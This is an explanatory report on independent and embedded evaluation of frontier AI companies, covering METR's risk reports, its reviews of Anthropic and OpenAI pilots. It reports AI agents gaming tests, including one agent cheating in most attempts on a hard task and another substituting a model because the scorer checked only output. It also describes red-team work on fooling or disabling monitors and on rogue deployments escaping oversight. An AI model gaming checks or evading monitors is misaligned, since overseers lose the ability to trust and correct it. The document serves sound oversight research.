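There is no public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models again in 2026, or that Google, Meta or any other developer joined a mutual testing exercise. The two companies came close to a second round, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Earlier in 2026, they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Each company would have got API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data. These terms appear in a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies later abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

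Researchers linked to one developer sometimes test other developers' models without such an agreement. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with Thinking Machines Lab, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, such as two rules in its developer's own guidelines. Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and that testing with the scenarios exposed contradictions in the written guidelines it examined. This kind of research can cover more companies than the 2025 exercise did, but a tester without an agreement cannot expect the developer to relax its safeguards or respond to the findings.

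Musk wants to go much further. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September the proposal was more specific. Each company would open its new model to competitors, who would run their own safety tests and raise the alarm if they found a problem. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

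### What stands in the way

Testing before release is more useful, because the developer can still fix or withhold the model. But it also gives a competitor an early look at what the model can do and where it fails. Companies are wary of revealing this even to evaluators who don't compete with them. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

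A particular fear is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Musk's solution is to audit the logs, since they would contain traces of a tester's attempt to copy a model. That might catch a crude attempt, but a thorough safety test also collects many answers, so the logs alone may not show how the tester intends to use them. Auditing also can't stop a rival's engineers from remembering what they saw. The deal that the two companies abandoned would have reduced the risk of distillation with its promise not to keep data, and limited what engineers could learn by leaving out unreleased models.

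Competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under it, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that his company did not intend to wait for one, and a day later OpenAI confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

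The lawsuit's claims, which are still unproven, concern slowing down, not testing. An exercise like the one in 2025 probably carries less legal risk, because publishing test results on a competitor's existing products doesn't oblige anyone to delay anything. An agreement to hold back models until rivals approved them would look much more like the conduct alleged in the complaint. That kind of cross-testing would do the most for safety, but it may also be the hardest to defend in court without an exemption.

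Liability could also discourage companies from taking part. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone harmed by the model could use the warning as evidence in court. Musk sees this as a strength of the proposal, since "the liability in that case would be enormous" and companies would have to take warnings seriously. Ehsan thinks it makes voluntary testing unstable, because companies can avoid accumulating written warnings by staying out. Both could be right, since the liability that pushes a company to act on a warning also gives it a reason to avoid receiving one. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing would have to be compulsory, but also warns that two dominant developers certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making AI much safer. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards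 body, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

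## How does an independent assessment work, and what follows from it?

In early 2026, METR examined unreleased models and internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither was part of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start running on their own without permission. METR called the exercise a pilot and was unusually open about what the companies had been able to keep out.

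### From agreement to publication

METR could not require companies to take part, so it began by negotiating contracts with them, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

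METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could publish. It then wrote a public report of more than 300 pages. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

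Outside testers usually examine one model around the time of its release. METR instead assessed each company as a whole, whether or not a release was coming. This approach suits the danger METR was studying, which can arise long before a company sells a model. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

Some of the evidence came from a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude and trying to get past the company's monitoring. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Anthropic was the first company to invite an outsider to do this. The project gave METR much deeper evidence about safeguards at Anthropic than at the other three companies, so the longer list of weaknesses for Anthropic doesn't show that its safeguards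 were worse.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR examined the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to start one, a motive for trying, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. A successful rogue deployment would require all three. Tests of a model can measure its abilities and, less reliably, its inclinations, but its opportunities depend on the company's permissions, monitoring and security.

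METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' means. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The agents did very well when they could easily check their progress. On the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, they recreated complex programs, including some that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code.

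The models were much worse at strategy. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs. Rein also put together 16 strategies that would have worked against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. An agent that can't recognise a good plan will probably struggle to come up with one.

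The motive METR found was fairly mundane. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and agents with more computing power can finish more. Agents often cheated on METR's hardest tests. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, an agent was supposed to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but its account was out of credit. It noted that the scorer would check only the output, searched online for a free model and used that instead.

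The 80% figure applies to one very hard task. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents, which 80,000 Hours explains by noting that cheating is this common only when a task is extremely difficult or impossible. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on real incidents, some public and some that companies had shared with it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. A real incident is harder to explain away than a staged one, which a model may recognise as a test. But METR could only count incidents that a company had noticed and chosen to share.

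As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled. Rein did this at Anthropic with modest effort. But he could plan in private, and the most capable models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR judged that if Anthropic's monitors had been reading Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

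This reassurance depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what a model is doing. If a company had trained its models to produce reasoning that looked good, it might mislead the monitors. The companies said they had not intentionally done this, and METR had to rely partly on their word. METR also ran its own checks, including measuring how well models did on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing.

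METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. 80,000 Hours dropped the "plausibly" and told its audience that models "now have" all three. METR's assessment was about the agents of February and March, so its conclusion about large deployments may no longer hold for the agents in use by December.

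### What the companies could keep out

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR announcing it. The four companies that METR names all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and then left or, if one did, what METR found there. The report is therefore better evidence about these four companies than about the industry.

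*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with exit clauses in general. They may encourage companies to take part, but they also let a developer keep bad findings from the public, who would learn only that a review had taken place. With a silent exit, the public would not know about the review at all. The option to exit silently also gave the companies some leverage over METR while they decided what to approve.

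The companies could also remove or anonymise any of their non-public information. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company from earlier, had told METR that it monitored only a third of its agents' work. Larkspur could have removed the figure or let METR publish it without naming the company. METR would have flagged the omission only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without a note. So when the report mentions no problem with a particular company's safeguards, the reader can't assume that METR found none.

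METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it disclosed that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful author drops weak claims, but METR admitted it had an extra reason to drop these. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

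All of these omissions would tend to make the companies look better. They give little reason to doubt METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since no company had an interest in exaggerating that. They are more worrying for the finding that agents couldn't make such deployments robust, because the missing details might have weakened it. But METR had seen the details it left out, and it stands by its conclusions. A fact that a company never showed METR is a harder problem, since METR could not have taken it into account.

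The 2026 arrangement was still an improvement, because the four companies could withhold their own information but had no right to approve the public report. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had needed OpenAI's approval before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could have objected to the conclusions themselves.

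### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews risk reports that companies write themselves. It published three such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic critique of it and sample data from earlier tests, and interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.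 METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list, and it had to take many of the company's statements on trust.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main doubt was whether Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts. For each redaction, METR also checked whether the stated reason was sound, whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought the redactions were justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the removed material about differences between its models. Anthropic then added some of this context to the public version.

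An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues in its report or answered them in conversation. It addressed more of them than the drop in numbers suggests, because some of the issues on the final list were new.

Anthropic then promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Opus 4.6 was the first model covered by the promise. Anthropic gave METR the report on 11 February 2026, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March.

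METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that the revision let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, as the likely source of dangerous goals, though other training stages could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not defined in testable terms what a model would need to be able to do to commit sabotage.

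METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak. Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial and behaved better because of it. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available to a company deciding whether to release a model.

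The same survey caused more problems in May, when METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report from February. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this claim mainly on the answers of 16 employees, whom it had asked whether modest improvements to the software around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

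The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers is far from a very low risk.

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not question the people who had given reassuring answers. Four of the five then moved to the "unlikely" option. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, but it had seen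 only summaries of these conversations. The survey's wording may also have steered people, since a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that a better survey would still have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

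METR therefore found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. The flaw matters because if Anthropic had used the same survey on a much more capable model, it could easily have got the same reassuring result, and there might have been no other evidence to check it against.

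METR expected Anthropic to respond by explaining that one employee had never directly answered the question and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not fix the survey or fill the gap in the argument.

Anthropic had the right to veto either of the 2026 reviews but didn't use it. The only redaction in either was one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR was also free to tell people that it was reviewing each report while the work was under way. Outsiders could therefore have noticed if Anthropic had blocked a review and it never appeared, whereas they could not have noticed a company silently leaving the Frontier Risk Report pilot.

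### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A company can respond to an outside finding by correcting a document, by improving a safeguard, or by delaying, restricting or cancelling a release. By METR's account, Anthropic responded to METR's three reviews mostly by correcting documents. These corrections help anyone who relies on the documents, but they don't make a model safer by themselves.

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked across the field for companies' responses to evaluation findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were bad results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.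 The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had credited the finding for it. This strict test would record no response from a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or that announced the fix without mentioning who had found the problem. For example, Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses that Rein found within a day, according to 80,000 Hours. The fix improved a safeguard, but it would count only if Anthropic itself had published it and credited him.

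So the share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much lower, and an evaluator who doesn't know whether a company fixed a flaw can't check whether the fix works. Governments did little to make up for this. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

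OpenAI consulted outside reviewers before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI acknowledged that once such a model is out, attackers can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the company can neither add safeguards nor take it back. Any outside advice therefore had to come before the release. To see how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology, chemistry and hacking, OpenAI planned to retrain it as an attacker might. It first tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini, and asked METR and other reviewers to examine the method and the early results. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b with their recommendations in mind.

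OpenAI asked for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned extra tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed.

Some of the changes gave OpenAI better evidence for its decision, although it did not adopt the one safeguard that METR had suggested. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated models' scores and reran all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on material closer to what the test measured, so that a low score would be more convincing.

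OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, but METR did ask what result would put a model in the "High" category of OpenAI's safety framework. An earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the classification could depend heavily on how OpenAI weighed that test. OpenAI first said it decided through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Without them, METR could help OpenAI test the model more rigorously but could not tell how close the results had come to "High".

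## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

METR could ask OpenAI for the thresholds it had set for gpt-oss, but could not look them up itself. An embedded evaluator might have been able to, because someone working inside a developer depends less on what the company chooses to send. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both took up the idea of embedding evaluators, and in November METR published what it had learned from eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

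### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the saved version a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses some of the most severe risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it.

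Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company, finishes training Larkspur 3 in January and plans to release it in June. Testers receive it in May. By then Larkspur's staff have spent four months using it to write code and prepare training data for Larkspur 4. If the model tampered with that data in February, the testers could still pass it in May, after the tampering had already affected Larkspur 4.

Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. A tester who receives only the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff run the model, or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Records of real work inside the company are also less affected by evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

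Apollo Research's main example in arguing for embedded evaluators is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. It is hard to dispute that a final-checkpoint test would have come too late to catch the problem, which arose much earlier in development. But an embedded evaluator might not have stopped the attack either, since OpenAI's own employees already had an employee's access and it still happened. An outsider could bring different incentives and, if the contract allows it, the freedom to tell the public. Apollo also has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work.

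### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026, Amodei publicly committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. He was responding to growing calls for the US government to step in and to the resignation that week of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Amodei offered the evaluators desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They would have the right to publish "key findings about risk levels, incidents, practices", and the access they did or didn't get, without editorial control from Anthropic.

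Musk and Altman expressed support within hours. Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would also have "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside organisations, according to an open letter signed six days later by more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The letter cites no such call from the head of Meta, although Meta, like Google, had shared non-public information with METR for its pilot earlier in the year.

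The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), tried to settle what embedding should mean before the companies settled it themselves. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better terms. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on what they find.
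2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access, speak directly to the company's board, and publish both findings and evidence. The company can redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
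4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing the evaluators or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The main exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The third condition goes beyond Amodei's pledge, a difference that mattered in November. As Ough describes it, the pledge gave evaluators the right to publish "key findings", while the letter also calls for them to publish the supporting evidence.

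METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August, before Amodei made the pledge. Anthropic has since said it is giving a METR team "employee-like" access. In September it also took on Accenture as an evaluator, on a much larger scale, and it plans to involve SecureBio. Accenture fits the letter's first condition poorly, because it and Anthropic have been developing AI products together for Accenture's clients since December 2025.

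OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four organisations, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims:

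- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If OpenAI's monitors can't detect the reasoning behind an attempt, a clean record of internal use means little, because the monitors might have missed attempts. An outsider testing the finished model could address only the claim about tests, and only partly. This pilot is a good example of what embedding makes possible, because the other three claims require access to training records, logs of internal use and the monitoring system.

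METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In the previous round, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

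Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

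### How the terms compare

The table compares METR's assessment at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots that have the most detailed public terms. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The details of METR's staffing and interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

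| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Equivalent of about two and a half full-time people | Six people | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Whether progress has accelerated, and how much of that is due to AI | Whether models subvert alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
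| Access | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models, forecasts; no use of the unreleased models themselves | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts |
| Who sets the questions | METR controls methods and conclusions; Anthropic can decline requests | Apollo tests four set claims | Transluce can ask for more access; OpenAI decides |
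| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Employee interviews | About 15 | Mainly with pre-approved staff; limits on publishing what they say | None mentioned in the published terms |

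The arrangements meet the letter's standards best on openness about their own limits. All three evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will receive its complete findings.

They do worst on access. Transluce says the access it has negotiated "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The redaction rights are also broader than the letter would allow, because they cover "non-public information", which includes nearly everything an evaluator goes inside the company to see.

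The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the strangest of these terms, because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangers can arise in models the public can't yet use. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but it can publish results only about models already on the market. The board committee will see its other results, but outsiders will have to trust that the committee acts on them.

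### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went into Anthropic to find out whether the company's AI was improving faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. It published its assessment on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access to internal data "unprecedented". The data included training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

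METR's main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best score rose before and after October 2025, and found that it rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward.

The scores of newer, unreleased Anthropic models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. With the released models alone, Mowshowitz notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. METR placed these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders normally never learn.

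The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index understates how good Anthropic's older models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

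Based on this and on evidence METR could not publish, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have accelerated as much.

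METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

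In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this figure and the estimate that progress has only doubled could both be true.

In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still contributes only a factor of 3, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3. Algorithmic progress must therefore go three times as fast to make overall progress go twice as fast.

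Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so to triple that pace, AI must multiply researchers' effective labour by nine. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

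Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because it compares an emoji poll with a very simple model. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

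### What readers couldn't see

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. METR published a table of what it had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can examine the benchmark trend, dispute the choice of models and reach their own estimate, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the apparent lack of bottlenecks is redacted. Those two findings matter most for what happens next, because an acceleration caused by AI could lead to further acceleration. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

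Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is serious, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help every rival and might speed up the race that Amodei says he wants to slow. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any good evidence about automated research, so the public may never see much of it under a contract like METR's.

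Anthropic could also limit what METR saw by declining individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could presumably have refused an employee doing the same job too, but METR could at least tell the public that the check had been planned.

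### The private version of the risk report

The clearest benefit of METR's access was that it could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Brinsa quotes another line from it: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

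A factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. Readers of the public version would have thought that Anthropic had ruled this out, while the private version showed that it hadn't. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

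METR also drew on the private version for the companion review, published the same day as the assessment, and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. No outsider could have known from the August report that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private, whereas a careful reader can often spot a weak argument, such as the one based on a staff survey that METR (2026) criticised in May.

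Cotra went further than the review and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated that it had met it. By then investors and the public had an independent estimate to compare with the company's own, though the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

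### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked in September how to ensure that the promised access would produce useful results. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could show readers only part of it. Critics of OpenAI's programme make the more basic complaint that its evaluators will not see enough.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. "Imagine being an 'employee' and only being allowed to talk" about company information with pre-approved colleagues, Von Arx said. In this view, interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they failed to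 ask about.

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an Apollo evaluator, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. Apollo most needs to hear from employees who are worried about safety, but this rule is most likely to discourage them because they may not want the company to know they raised a concern.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Larkspur tells an evaluator that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, and Larkspur declines to confirm this. The evaluator can't repeat what the engineer said, but can tell the public that the company refused to confirm something and how that limits the conclusions. With the right logs, the evaluator could prove the point without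 Larkspur's help, so this rule gives the company more power when evaluators have less access to records.

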